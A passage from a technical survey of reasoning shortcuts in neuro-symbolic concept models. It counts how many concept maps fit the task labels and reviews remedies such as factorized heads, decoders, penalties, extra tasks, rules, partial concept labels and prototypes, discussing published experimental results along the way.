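The proof for digit sums fails if certain pairs are missing. With the 16 even-odd pairs, a shared head has 36 admissible maps (derived in the previous section), while separate heads have $6^4 = 1{,}296$. With separate heads, the value the left network assigns to a 0 constrains the value the right network assigns to a 6, but not the value the left network assigns to a 6. Each of the two groups of digits therefore splits into two independent sets of equations, and each set has six solutions.

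Even a count of 2 can be too high. Marconato and colleagues trained shared heads on just three sums: $0 + 1 = 1$, $0 + 2 = 2$ and $1 + 3 = 4$. If the head reports $a$ for a 0, these sums force

$$\alpha(1) = 1 - a, \quad \alpha(2) = 2 - a, \quad \alpha(3) = 3 + a,$$

so $a$ is 0 or 1. The only alternative to the intended map reports 1, 0, 1 and 4 for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. It gets every digit wrong and every sum right.

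Over ten runs, the Semantic Loss models had an average F1 score of 99.5 out of 100 on the sums and 0.0 on the digits. These models compute the sum in an additional network layer, so they could score high on the sums even if the reported digits did not add up. Still, a digit score of zero matches what the wrong map would produce. If each run were equally likely to learn either map, about half would have learned the right one. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also scored 0.0 on the digits, but they reached only about 68 on the sums, so they are weaker evidence about models that fit their labels.

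### When the parts don't come apart

In the car example with two concepts, pedestrian and red light, factorization would remove every shortcut. If the scene contains neither, the car must go, so both outputs have to be "no". If there is only a pedestrian, the "red light" output is still "no", because it depends only on red lights, so the "pedestrian" output has to be "yes" to make the car stop. By the same reasoning, the "red light" output has to be "yes" when there is a red light, so only one of the 27 admissible maps remains.

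But this head is hard to build. Pedestrians and traffic lights have no fixed places in a camera image, so a developer can't assign one fixed crop to the pedestrian output and another to the red-light output. A pedestrian detector could choose the crops, but training it would require labeled pedestrians, which amounts to supplying the concept labels indirectly.

A detector that only finds objects, without naming them, doesn't need those labels. A shared head could then classify each object as a pedestrian, a red light or something else, and the car would stop if any object fell into the first two classes. Labels for whether the car stops would leave four possible maps from true to predicted classes. The head can assign pedestrians to either of the first two classes, and likewise red lights, because both classes make the car stop, so it can still classify every pedestrian as a red light. Factorization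 separates one object from another, but it does little to resolve ambiguity about the type of a single object.

A detector can also miss a pedestrian, which leaves the head with no crop to classify. If a crop includes part of a neighboring object, the head's output for one object can depend on the other, and the counts for factorized heads no longer apply.

### Attributes of a single object

Cropping cannot separate attributes that belong to the same object. Any crop that shows the shape of a red cube also shows its color, so a head that predicts both from that crop can mix them.

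Factorizing the head can rule out many admissible maps. Suppose the label records whether two objects match in both shape and color, with three possible shapes and three possible colors. A shared head that takes whole objects as input can permute the nine shape-color combinations in any way, since two objects match exactly when their permuted versions do. This gives $9! = 362{,}880$ admissible maps. If one part of the head depended only on shape and another only on color, $3! \cdot 3! = 36$ would remain.

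Tiwari and colleagues try to obtain this separation through training, by dividing the representation of each object into subspaces for attributes such as shape, color and material, each with its own prediction head. A penalty discourages correlations between the subspaces, but low correlation is a weaker condition than factorization. Suppose that shape and color vary independently and each have two equally common values, coded as bits. If the "color" output is the exclusive or of the two bits, it is uncorrelated with a correct "shape" output even though it depends on both attributes. Swapping the two attributes would also satisfy the penalty. Tiwari and colleagues therefore add concept labels for between 1% and 15% of the training data. On CLEVR, a dataset of rendered geometric scenes with 70,000 training images, 1% is 700 images.

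### Separate outputs on a shared network

Giving each concept its own output unit does not factorize the head either. For the driving dataset BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues used a head with 21 outputs, one per concept. A pretrained network reduced each camera frame to 2,048 numbers, and fully connected layers computed all the outputs from them, so every output could respond to anything in the frame that those numbers captured.

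Their count for the whole task assumes more separation than this head has. For each turning decision, left or right, they find seven concept vectors that permit the turn and 57 that don't. They then multiply the counts for moving or stopping, turning left and turning right:

$$7^7 \cdot 280^{280} \cdot \left(7^7 \cdot 57^{57}\right)^2,$$

which has 904 digits. Multiplying is correct only if the concepts behind one decision never affect what the head reports about another. Without that restriction, all $280 \cdot 57 \cdot 57 = 909{,}720$ concept vectors with the label "stop, no turns" can map to one another. If they all occur in training, this label alone contributes $909{,}720^{909{,}720}$ possibilities, a number with about 5.4 million digits.

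In a typical bottleneck model for photographs, a head can predict throat color from the wing if the two parts' appearances are correlated in the training images. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) limits which features each output can use. The model recognizes 200 bird species from 312 yes-or-no attributes. A pretrained vision transformer divides each photograph into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and computes features for each one. For each of 12 body parts, an attention mechanism forms a weighted average of these features, called a part token. A fixed table assigns 293 of the attributes to parts, and each attribute's output uses only the token for its part. The other 19 attributes, which concern overall size and shape, use a separate token for the whole bird.

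The table guarantees that the output for throat color never uses the wing token, but the throat token may still not describe the throat. To make the tokens match their names, Ramachandram adds a loss that pulls each part's attention toward the annotated position of that part. The patch with the most attention lay within one patch of the annotated position in 8.0% of cases without this loss, 52.8% with positions annotated in about 27 training images, and 70.4% with all 5,394 training images annotated.

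Species accuracy barely reflected this difference, at 86.4% without the loss and 88.9% with full annotation. The average AUC of the concept scores also rose only slightly, from 73.3 to 75.7. AUC measures how well a score ranks birds with an attribute above birds without it (50 is chance, 100 is perfect). A token in the wrong place can still predict throat color fairly well, because the attributes of a bird species occur together.

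This remedy is only partial, even when the attention is in the right place. Ramachandram trains the model on concept labels as well as species labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether routing would identify concepts from species labels alone. All attributes of a part also share one token (15 attributes for the throat and 40 for the tail), so the model can still mix a tail's color with its pattern. A vision transformer exchanges information among all patches before the part tokens attend to them, so the features of a throat patch may already contain information about the wing.

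## Preventing merged concepts and adding tasks or rules

A factorized head that fits the labels can still merge concept values, as when it outputs 0 for every even digit, or relabel them, as when it flips both bits in XOR. Developers can rule out such mappings without annotating any concepts by requiring the concepts to carry enough information to rebuild the input, training on a second task that uses the same concepts, or adding rules that the concepts must obey. Each of these methods can be used with a factorized head.

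### Rebuilding the input

To prevent merging, a developer can add a *decoder*, a second network that rebuilds the input from the head's output, and include the reconstruction error in the training loss. If the head reports 0 for both 0s and 2s, the decoder receives the same symbol in both cases and cannot know which digit to draw. Perfect reconstruction therefore requires

$$\alpha(g) \neq \alpha(g') \quad \text{for all } g \neq g' \text{ in the support,}$$

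so the concept map must be one-to-one on the training data.

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, work out what this does to the count for an unrestricted head when every combination occurs. The first of the $n_y$ concept vectors with label $y$ can go to any of the $n_y$ vectors with that label, the second to any of the $n_y - 1$ left over, and so on. The product of the $n_y^{n_y}$ becomes

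$$\prod_y n_y!$$

In the XOR task, this lowers the number of maps from $2^2 \cdot 2^2 = 16$ to $2! \cdot 2! = 4$. For the parity of two digits from 0 to 3, perfect reconstruction leaves a shared head with only the 8 maps that keep all four digits distinct. Each of these maps may swap 0 and 2, may swap 1 and 3, and may exchange the even digits with the odd ones.

| Task and head | Labels only | Labels and perfect reconstruction |
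|---|---|---|
| Two-bit XOR, unrestricted | 16 | 4 |
| Car with two concepts, unrestricted | 27 | 6 |
| Three-bit XOR, unrestricted | 65,536 | 576 |
| Sum of two digits from 0 to 9, unrestricted | about $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ | about $1.2 \times 10^{49}$ |
| Parity of two digits from 0 to 3, separate heads | 512 | 32 |
| Parity of two digits from 0 to 3, shared head | 32 | 8 |

Relabelings remain possible because the decoder is trained too. If the head outputs 0 for every image of a 2 and 2 for every image of a 0, the decoder learns to draw a 2 when its input is 0.

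One-to-one maps can also change concepts in more complicated ways than renaming them. In three-bit XOR, a head could swap 000 with 011 and leave the other six vectors unchanged. No information is lost, but the meaning of the second output then depends on the other bits. Only 24 of the 576 maps are renamings, which reorder the bits and flip an even number of them. Marconato, Teso and Passerini trained a model on this task with and without a decoder, and it learned a shortcut both times.

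### Keeping style out of the way

A decoder can't redraw a particular handwritten 2 from the symbol "2" alone, because it also needs the slant and thickness of the strokes. The head therefore outputs style variables along with the concepts. But if the style variables can encode anything, they can also encode which digit it was, and the concept output can then merge digits without making the reconstruction worse.

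Marconato and colleagues rule out the loophole by assumption. Their Proposition 6 requires the predicted concepts to depend only on the true concepts and the style variables only on the true style, with the same separation in the decoder. The reconstruction loss doesn't enforce this separation, because any style variable that helps reconstruct the image lowers the loss.

Missing combinations also weaken the constraint. In the even-odd digit task, if the decoder rebuilds each image from its own digit, only two of a shared head's 36 maps remain possible, the intended map and the one that shifts every digit by 5. If the decoder rebuilds both images from both digits, four remain possible. One of these assigns 4 to both 0 and 8, and the decoder can still distinguish them because they are paired with different digits in training.

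Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction on this task with shared heads, but it did not help any of their three methods. The F1 score on the digits stayed at or below 0.1 out of 100. On the sums, the Semantic Loss models still scored 99.5, but Logic Tensor Networks fell from 98.1 to 76.3. The surviving shortcut would produce a digit score near zero because it misreads all ten digits, but so would many of the merging maps. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the decoders failed to prevent merging or training settled on the wrong one-to-one map.

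### Penalties that only discourage merging

An entropy penalty is cheaper, since it needs no decoder. Marconato and colleagues use

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p(c_i)),$$

where $p(c_i)$ is how often the head reports each value of concept $i$ across the data, and the entropy $H$ is scaled so that it equals 1 when all values are equally common. A head that reports 0 for every even digit never uses the value 2, which raises the penalty.

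The penalty ranks the maps that fit the labels but doesn't rule any out, so 32 maps still fit the parity task with a shared head. If the four digits are equally common, the 8 one-to-one maps tie for the best score, because each uses every value as often as the intended map does.

Even a penalty of zero doesn't guarantee distinct outputs. Suppose the head assigns probability one half each to 0 and 2 for every even digit, and one half each to 1 and 3 for every odd digit. The parity of the sum is always right and all four values are equally common, but the output no longer distinguishes 0 from 2. An unrestricted head can also merge concepts when its outputs are definite. In three-bit XOR, it can output 000 for every input with label 0 and 111 for every input with label 1. Each bit is then 0 and 1 equally often, but the head uses only two of the eight concept vectors.

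A *contrastive* penalty pulls together the outputs for two altered copies of one image and pushes apart the outputs for different images. This also favors heads that spread their outputs over many values. But the penalty doesn't use digit labels, so it sometimes pushes apart the outputs for two images of a 3, and a head with only four possible outputs can't give every image a different one. Like the entropy penalty, it has the same value for a relabeling as for the intended map.

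On the even-odd task, the entropy penalty left the digit score at 0.1 for DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss. For Logic Tensor Networks, it raised the digit score from 0.3 to 53.9, but the score on the sums fell from 98.1 to 81.9. On the driving dataset BDD-OIA, it raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 48.1, closing less than half of the gap to the head trained directly on concept labels, and left the score on the actions about the same. Marconato and colleagues warn that pushing the values of every concept to be equally common can conflict with the task. For example, pedestrians are absent from most driving scenes, so a penalty that favors predicting them in half of the scenes pushes the head toward errors.

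Some penalties make a perfect fit impossible. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that concept smoothing, which discourages overconfident concept predictions, changes the optimum of training and may make the model fit the labels less well. When a penalty rules out a perfect fit, a count of perfectly fitting maps no longer describes the solutions that training reaches.

### A second task on the same concepts

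Relabelings are easier to remove with a second label. Suppose each input comes with labels for several tasks that use the same concepts, each with its own known rule $\beta^{*(t)}$. An admissible map must now satisfy

$$\beta^{*(t)}(\alpha(g)) = \beta^{*(t)}(g) \quad \text{for every task } t \text{ and every } g \text{ in the support.}$$

The admissible set is therefore the intersection of the sets for the single tasks, which is Proposition 4 of Marconato and colleagues.

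For XOR, a factorized head leaves one shortcut, which flips both bits. Adding a second label that is 1 only if both bits are 1 removes this shortcut, because the flip turns (1,1) into (0,0) and so changes the second label from 1 to 0. Only the intended map remains. An unrestricted head would still have four admissible maps, because (0,1) and (1,0) agree on both labels. Reconstruction would cut these to two, the identity and the map that swaps the bits. A factorized head rules out the swap, which no symmetric rule can do.

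A second task helps only if it gives different labels to some concept vectors that the first task labels the same. A label for "the bits are equal" would add nothing to XOR, since it is the XOR label with 0 and 1 swapped. In the parity task, a label for "at least one digit is 0" would force a shared head to identify 0s correctly. That would leave two of the 8 one-to-one maps, because 1 and 3 could still be swapped.

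The overview describes *knowledge complexity*, a measure from a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues of how much a rule constrains the concepts. It is the average number of concept vectors that a label rules out. For XOR it is 2, and adding the second label raises it to 2.5 if all combinations are equally common. The maximum is 3, where each label leaves only one possible vector. Yang and colleagues prove that below the maximum, an unrestricted head can predict the labels perfectly and still have an arbitrarily large concept loss. Adding tasks therefore gives no guarantee about such a head's concepts until the last ambiguity is gone.

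Marconato and colleagues tested a second task by adding products to the three sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, which on their own leave one shortcut. The products alone require

$$\alpha(0) \cdot \alpha(1) = 0, \quad \alpha(0) \cdot \alpha(2) = 0, \quad \alpha(1) \cdot \alpha(3) = 3.$$

So the head can swap 1 and 3 and map 2 to any digit, but it must map 0 to 0. Marconato and colleagues count $2 \cdot 4 = 8$ such maps, which assumes that the head outputs only the digits 0 to 3. With all ten digits, there are 20. In either case, the sum shortcut maps 0 to another digit, which the products rule out, so only the intended map satisfies both tasks.

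| Training labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

These are F1 scores on the digits, averaged over ten runs. With products alone, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Network models always misread one of the four digits. The equations imply that it is the 2, since no other digit can be wrong on its own. Adding a second task was the only remedy without concept labels that worked for all three methods when Marconato and colleagues tested such remedies on biased training sets. However, somebody has to design the second task and collect its labels.

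### Extra rules

A developer may also know facts about the concepts that don't involve any label. Suppose the bits in the XOR task are never both 1. If the model doesn't enforce this rule, the head can map the three remaining vectors in $2^3 = 8$ ways and still get every label right. If the model may never output (1,1), then (0,0) can only map to itself, which leaves four ways.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) tests how models respond as rules are added. It starts from the four sums of MNIST-Half and adds up to three more, each with its own rule and training pairs. The paper's method stores the rules in a matrix, so a broken rule sends a training signal directly to the outputs responsible. NeurASP, which connects a network to a logic solver, appears in two versions, one listing every valid digit pair and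 one using the original arithmetic rule. The table shows the percentage of digits each model read correctly, next to the number of maps that fit the sums for a shared head.

| Sums in training | Maps | Matrix method | NeurASP, pairs listed | NeurASP, original | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0+0, 0+1, 2+3, 2+4 | 3 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| The same and 0+2 | 1 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 41.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
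| The same, 0+2 and 0+3 | 1 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| The same, 0+2 and 0+4 | 1 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 23.2 | 19.1 |
| The same, 0+2, 0+3 and 0+4 | 1 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 27.1 | 19.1 |

The 41% in the first row is almost exactly the share of 0s and 1s among the test images (2,115 of 5,139). A model that learns either of the two shortcuts in this task classifies 0 and 1 correctly and misclassifies 2, 3 and 4, so these models very probably learned one of them.

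Adding the sum 0+2 forces $\alpha(2) = 2$, and the two sums that include a 2 then determine 3 and 4. The concepts are therefore identifiable from the second row on, and the later sums are redundant in theory. The matrix method still improved from 68.3% to 99.5% with those later sums. Logic Tensor Networks never improved. Some of these models evidently never reached the perfect fit that identifiability assumes.

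Takemura and Inoue conclude that methods with an explicit output for each logical statement benefit from extra rules, while fuzzy and probabilistic methods do not. The claim about probabilistic methods is doubtful. Their table lists 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for DeepStochLog, a probabilistic method, which they treat as percentages. If these values are fractions instead, they match the original NeurASP's results almost exactly, and DeepStochLog would count as a success.

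A model can satisfy a rule of the form "if A, then B" by never predicting A. In another experiment, Takemura and Inoue removed the labels of all 6s from a digit data set and added a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 after a half turn, it is a 6. The Semantic Loss model never predicted a 9 for a rotated 6 in the test set, so it never broke the rule, but it recognized none of the 6s. The matrix method recognized 92.3% of them and DeepStochLog 97.7%.

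### Rules with weights

Experts' rules are sometimes wrong. If a hard rule forbids a combination that does occur, it excludes the intended map along with the shortcuts. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, therefore make unlikely combinations costly instead of impossible. Each concept vector $c$ gets a weight $w(c) = e^{-sE(c)}$, where $E(c)$ adds up the costs of the rules it breaks and $s$ sets the strength of the prior. The probability of a label becomes

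$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{c:\, \beta^*(c) = y} p(c \mid x)\, w(c)}{\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, w(c)}.$$

While the head is still uncertain, the weights favor concept vectors that break fewer rules, so they can steer training toward one map over another. Once the head puts all its probability on a single vector with the correct label, both sums contain only that vector's term. The weight then cancels, and the label has probability 1 however many rules the vector breaks. Every map that fits the labels still fits them perfectly, so the admissible set is unchanged. Song and Hoehndorf prove that only an infinitely strong prior, which amounts to a hard rule, excludes any of these maps.

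In return, errors in the rules have a limited effect on the prior. If they change each concept vector's cost by at most $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of its prior probability changes by at most $2s\varepsilon$. In Song and Hoehndorf's experiments on driving scenes and digit tasks, the prior improved the concepts only when its rules resolved an ambiguity the labels had left open.

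## Partial and stratified concept labels

Decoders, extra tasks and rules all restrict the concept map without annotating a single concept. A concept label is more direct. If an annotator marks a scene as containing a pedestrian, every map that reports no pedestrian for it drops out. Marconato and colleagues add such labels to the count in their Proposition 5. Suppose annotators record the concepts in a set $I$ for every input whose true concept vector belongs to a set $S$. If the input determines its true concepts, a head that fits these annotations perfectly satisfies

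$$\alpha_i(g) = g_i \quad \text{for every } g \in S \text{ and every } i \in I.$$

An admissible map must satisfy both this condition and the one on the task labels. If the annotators label every concept for every vector, so that $I$ contains all the concepts and $S$ all the vectors, the identity is the only admissible map.

Now suppose that annotators record whole vectors, but only some of them, and that every combination of concepts occurs in training. Let $\nu_y$ be the number of annotated vectors with task label $y$. For an unrestricted head, each of these vectors has one permitted output instead of $n_y$, so the number of admissible maps falls to

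$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y - \nu_y}.$$

If the map must also be one-to-one, for instance because a decoder rebuilds the input perfectly, then an annotated vector occupies its own output and no other vector can use it. The rest have to share what is left, which gives

$$\prod_y (n_y - \nu_y)!$$

The two formulas imply different ways to distribute the labels. In the first, every annotated vector divides the count by $n_y$, however many others in its stratum already have labels. Spreading labels over strata of equal size therefore gains nothing, and if the sizes differ, the largest stratum should be labeled first. In the second, the first annotation in a stratum divides the count by $n_y$, the next by $n_y - 1$, and the last by 1. Each further annotation in a stratum divides the count by a smaller factor, so it is better to spread labels across strata.

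| Annotated vectors | Maps left | One-to-one maps left |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bit XOR: none | 16 | 4 |
| Two-bit XOR: (0,0) and (1,1), with the same task label | 4 | 2 |
| Two-bit XOR: (0,0) and (0,1), one per task label | 4 | 1 |
| Three-bit XOR: two with the same task label | 4,096 | 48 |
| Three-bit XOR: one per task label | 4,096 | 36 |
| Car: the "go" vector and one "stop" vector | 9 | 2 |
| Car: two "stop" vectors | 3 | 1 |

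For the car, spreading the concept labels over "stop" and "go" is worse than putting them all on "stop". Only one concept vector leads to "go", so the task label already determines the concepts, and annotating a "go" example adds nothing.

Annotators can also save work by recording only some of the concepts. In the XOR task, recording the first bit of all four vectors leaves a single map, because the task label and the first bit determine the second bit. For the car, recording only whether a pedestrian is present leaves 4 of the 27 maps. All four identify pedestrians correctly and differ only in the value they assign to the light when a pedestrian is present. Pedestrian labels would therefore be enough for the ambulance, which may cross red lights.

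### Labels that work by elimination

A factorized head needs fewer annotations because what it learns about a concept value applies in every combination that includes that value. Two maps fit the XOR task with such a head, the intended one and the one that flips both bits. A single label on either bit rules out the flip. For three-bit XOR with separate heads, four maps fit the task. One label leaves two of them, and a label on a second bit leaves only the intended map.

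In the digit-parity task, labeling one digit from each parity stratum rules out no more maps than labeling two digits of the same parity. With digits from 0 to 3 and a shared head, 32 maps fit the task labels. Suppose annotators can label only two of the four digits. If they label 0 and 1, the head can still output 0 or 2 for a 2, and 1 or 3 for a 3, which leaves four maps. If they label 0 and 2, the head can still output 1 or 3 for each odd digit, which also leaves four.

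This changes if something prevents the head from merging digits. Eight maps then remain before labeling. Labeling 0 also fixes 2, since 2 is the only even output left, but the odd digits can still be swapped. Two maps therefore remain, and labeling 2 as well doesn't narrow them further. Labeling 1 instead of 2 fixes both odd digits and leaves one map. Stratification helps here because each label also settles an unlabeled digit by elimination, which works only if the head can't assign the same output to two digits.

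Some tasks prevent a model from merging concepts even when the model has no decoder. One example is classifying 4-by-4 Sudoku boards of handwritten digits, labeled only as valid or invalid. Every row of a valid board contains all four digits, so a shared head that merged two of them would make valid boards count as invalid. All $4! = 24$ ways of renaming the digits still fit the labels, but annotating three of the digits identifies all four.

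Whether the digits share a concept head also affects how much partial labels narrow the learned concepts. If the parity task used separate heads for the left and right digits, annotators could label every left digit and 16 maps would still be possible for the right digit.

### Final labels and concept values

A developer can spread annotations across task labels or across concept values. Task labels are convenient because the training set already contains them, but sampling images from each one doesn't guarantee that the annotations cover every concept. For the car, if the developer annotates one "stop" image and one "go" image, the first might show a red light and the second an empty road, with no pedestrian in either.

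The even-odd digit task is a worse case. Its training sums are 6, 10 and 12, and each can come from a pair of even digits or a pair of odd digits. With a shared head, annotating one even pair and one odd pair would leave only the intended map. But suppose a developer annotates one random pair for each sum, and even and odd pairs are equally common for each. A quarter of the time, the three annotated pairs will be all even or all odd, which leaves six maps even though every task label has an annotated example.

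Annotating every concept value can still leave the concepts ambiguous if the head is unrestricted. In the XOR task, annotating (0,0) and (1,1) shows both bits at both values, but an unrestricted head can still map (0,1) and (1,0) each to itself or to the other, since both have the same XOR label. With two digits, annotations for an unrestricted head therefore have to cover all 100 concept vectors, while those for a shared head only have to cover the ten digit values.

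Random selection covers values slowly. If ten digits are equally common, the first random image always shows a new digit, the second does so with probability 9/10, and so on. The expected number of images until every digit has a label is

$$10\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{10}\right) \approx 29.3,$$

compared with 10 if someone picks one image of each. Ten random images cover all ten digits only about once in 2,800 attempts, and it takes 44 to make full coverage 90% likely.

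Rare concepts make the difference larger. The published concept list for the driving dataset BDD-OIA gives 150 occurrences of the concept "no lane on the left". If that figure refers to the whole dataset of about 22,500 frames, the concept appears in about one frame in 150, and a random sample of 126 frames would miss it 43% of the time. Finding such frames in order to label them also takes work, but the task labels can narrow the search, since a missing left lane rules out a left turn.

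The share of annotated images therefore doesn't indicate how well the labels cover the concepts. For example, Tiwari and colleagues tested shares from 1% to 15%, and 1% of CLEVR is 700 images. Each CLEVR scene has at least three objects, and color, the attribute with the most values, has eight. A random 1% should contain more than 250 examples of every color, so going from 1% to 15% mostly adds examples of values that are already labeled and hardly improves coverage.

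### How few labels can be enough

Takemura and colleagues derive bounds on the number of labels needed to find the intended map. In their setting, a learner picks one of the network's outputs, and an annotator who is never wrong names the concept value that it should stand for. (In the digit tasks, there is one such output for each digit.) The learner can choose each question in light of the earlier answers. If there are $k$ shortcuts, the learner has to tell $k + 1$ maps apart. With $r$ concept values, each answer has at most $r$ outcomes, so $q$ answers can distinguish at most $r^q$ maps. Any strategy therefore needs at least

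$$\lceil \log_r(k+1) \rceil$$

labels, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the other direction, it is always enough to ask about every output on which the candidate maps disagree. Their theorem is for one-to-one maps, and for those even one question fewer is enough, because the last value follows by elimination.

In their four-digit example, where 0 and 3 must add up to 3 and so must 1 and 2, eight one-to-one maps fit, so the minimum is two labels. Labels on 0 and 1 achieve it. Labels on 0 and 3 don't, since the first already implies the second. (The introduction of the paper puts the number of maps left after a label on 1 at four. The correct number is two, as in its own worked example.)

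The parity task with merging ruled out also has eight maps and needs at least two labels; labels on 0 and 1 are enough. If merging is possible, there are 32 maps, and the lower bound of three labels is too low even for this small task. All four digits need labels, because a label on one digit determines nothing about another beyond its parity.

Takemura and colleagues propose choosing each label by finding the output on which the remaining maps give the largest number of different answers. This needs at most $k$ labels and never more than the number of disputed outputs, but it requires a complete list of the remaining maps. A simpler procedure finds any one shortcut, labels an output that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats. They tested this simpler procedure on the eight rsbench tasks without requiring one-to-one maps. It needed one label for each of three digit tasks and two for the even-odd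 task. On BDD-OIA, which they represented by a few made-up examples, it had to label all 21 outputs.

The simple procedure failed on two tasks even after 100 rounds, probably because of the implementation or how the tasks were encoded. Each round labels a previously unlabeled output, and the two tasks have 8 and 21 outputs, so the procedure as described must finish within 21 rounds, although perhaps with more labels than necessary. Takemura and colleagues consider the failures consistent with their proof that finding the smallest sufficient set of labels is NP-hard, but that result doesn't explain them.

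### Two labeled digits in training

The query bounds and Proposition 5 both assume that a label determines the output for all images with the same concepts. In practice, the model must learn that output from a limited number of labeled images while also fitting the task labels.

Marconato and colleagues tested this on the even-odd task with shared heads by adding concept labels for the digits 4 and 9. In theory these two labels are enough, because the label on 4 determines the other even digits through the sums, and the label on 9 determines the other odd ones. The table shows F1 scores on the digits out of 100, averaged over ten runs.

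| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With labels on 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| With these labels and reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| With these labels and the entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| With all three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The labels alone barely helped two of the methods, Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog. This doesn't contradict the count, because these models didn't fit the concept labels. The best Logic Tensor Network run output only three different digits. Two of the 36 maps that fit the sums also use only three digits (one uses 2, 4 and 6), and both misread every 4 and every 9. Marconato and colleagues had found that concept labels interfered with the training of Logic Tensor Networks, and they gave the labels a weight of only 0.01. DeepProbLog also misread the labeled digits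 and scored only 84.9 on the sums.

The Semantic Loss models learned to read 4s and 9s, but they learned almost nothing about the other eight digits from the sums. Reading only two of the ten digits correctly would give a score of about 20, and they scored 21.5. They still scored 99.3 on the sums because a separate layer predicts the sum, and it can be right even when the reported digits don't add up to it. Inferring the other even digits from 4 is valid only if the model adds its reported digits to get the sum.

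Adding the entropy penalty made the largest difference for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, plausibly because the penalty and the labels rule out different mistakes. A model that uses only three digits scores badly on the penalty. A map that shifts every digit by 5 does as well on the penalty as the intended map, but the labels exclude it.

### One labeled image per concept value

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, distribute their labels differently. Instead of labeling every image of two digits, they label one image of each of the ten. They also change the head so that the labeled images take part in every prediction. A network $f$ turns each image into a vector, called an embedding. The average embedding of the labeled images with concept value $c$ is the *prototype* $\mu_c$, and the head computes

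$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert f(x) - \mu_c \rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert f(x) - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2}}.$$

A prototype-based head is likely to assign an image the concept value whose prototype is nearest. In an ordinary head, a training step on an image without concept labels depends only on whether the predicted concepts agree with the task label. With prototypes, the step also depends on how similar the image is to each example that has concept labels.

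They compare this method with training on task labels alone and with a control that uses the same labeled images without prototypes. The control's network first trains on those images and more than 150 altered copies of them. Besides the even-odd task, they use Kand-Logic, in which a model must recognize patterns of figures with three shapes and three colors. They label nine examples for Kand-Logic. They report F1 scores for the concepts.

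| Task and training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odd digits: no concept labels | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| The same: ten labeled images, no prototypes | 55 | 42 | 39 |
| The same: ten labeled images, prototypes | 96 | 98 | 95 |
| Kand-Logic: no concept labels | 25 | 20 | 22 |
| The same: nine labeled examples, no prototypes | 91 | 90 | 90 |
| The same: nine labeled examples, prototypes | 94 | 92 | 90 |

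Andolfi and Giunchiglia also repeated the labeling of every 4 and 9, which gave scores of 1, 22 and 12. If the training pairs are equally common, half of the 6,720 pairs contain an annotation. Ten labeled images without prototypes did much better than these thousands of labels, so covering every digit evidently matters more in training than the number of labels suggests. That control also differs in that its network is trained on the labeled images before any sums. Prototypes account for the rest of the gain on digits but add almost nothing on Kand-Logic.

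The paper also shows theoretically that, if the embeddings are separable, labeling one image per concept value excludes as many shortcuts as labeling every image. Separability here means that all images with the same concept value are nearest to the same prototype, and that different values have different prototypes. When a value has only one labeled image, that image's embedding is the value's prototype. All other images with that value must then be nearest to it too, so the head assigns them the correct value whatever the task labels are. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the separability assumption, and experiments must determine whether training produces separable embeddings.

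Andolfi and Giunchiglia left some concept values on Kand-Logic without any labeled example and placed the prototypes for those values at random near the average of the others. With one value missing, the DeepProbLog score fell from 94 to 65, and with two missing it fell to 42. If the head could not merge values, a single missing shape or color would follow from the other two by elimination. The drop suggests that elimination can't be relied on in training, which is a reason to label every value even when one of them is redundant by the count.

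On BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 frames with all 21 concepts, less than 1% of the training set. The concept score rose from 8 to 16, but with standard deviations of about 14 points, this is weak evidence of better concepts. Marconato and colleagues report a score of 39.4 for the same method without concept labels, so the two evaluations are not comparable. There is better evidence that prototypes reduce merging, since a measure of how many distinct concepts the model collapses into one fell from 82% to 35%. As Andolfi and Giunchiglia added more frames without concept labels, the concepts of a standard DeepProbLog model got worse, even though it also trained on the annotated frames. The prototype model's concepts held steady. This suggests that a fixed set of concept labels can lose influence over an ordinary head as the rest of the data grows.

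*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti et al., 2026) keeps the prototypes but replaces the part of the training loss that developers have to design for each task. Its method, Soft-PNet, starts from a stored list of concept vectors that satisfy the rules. For each training input, it keeps a few vectors that give the correct task label, weights them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the head toward the weighted average. A random search keeps adding alternatives so that the head isn't stuck with a bad initial selection.

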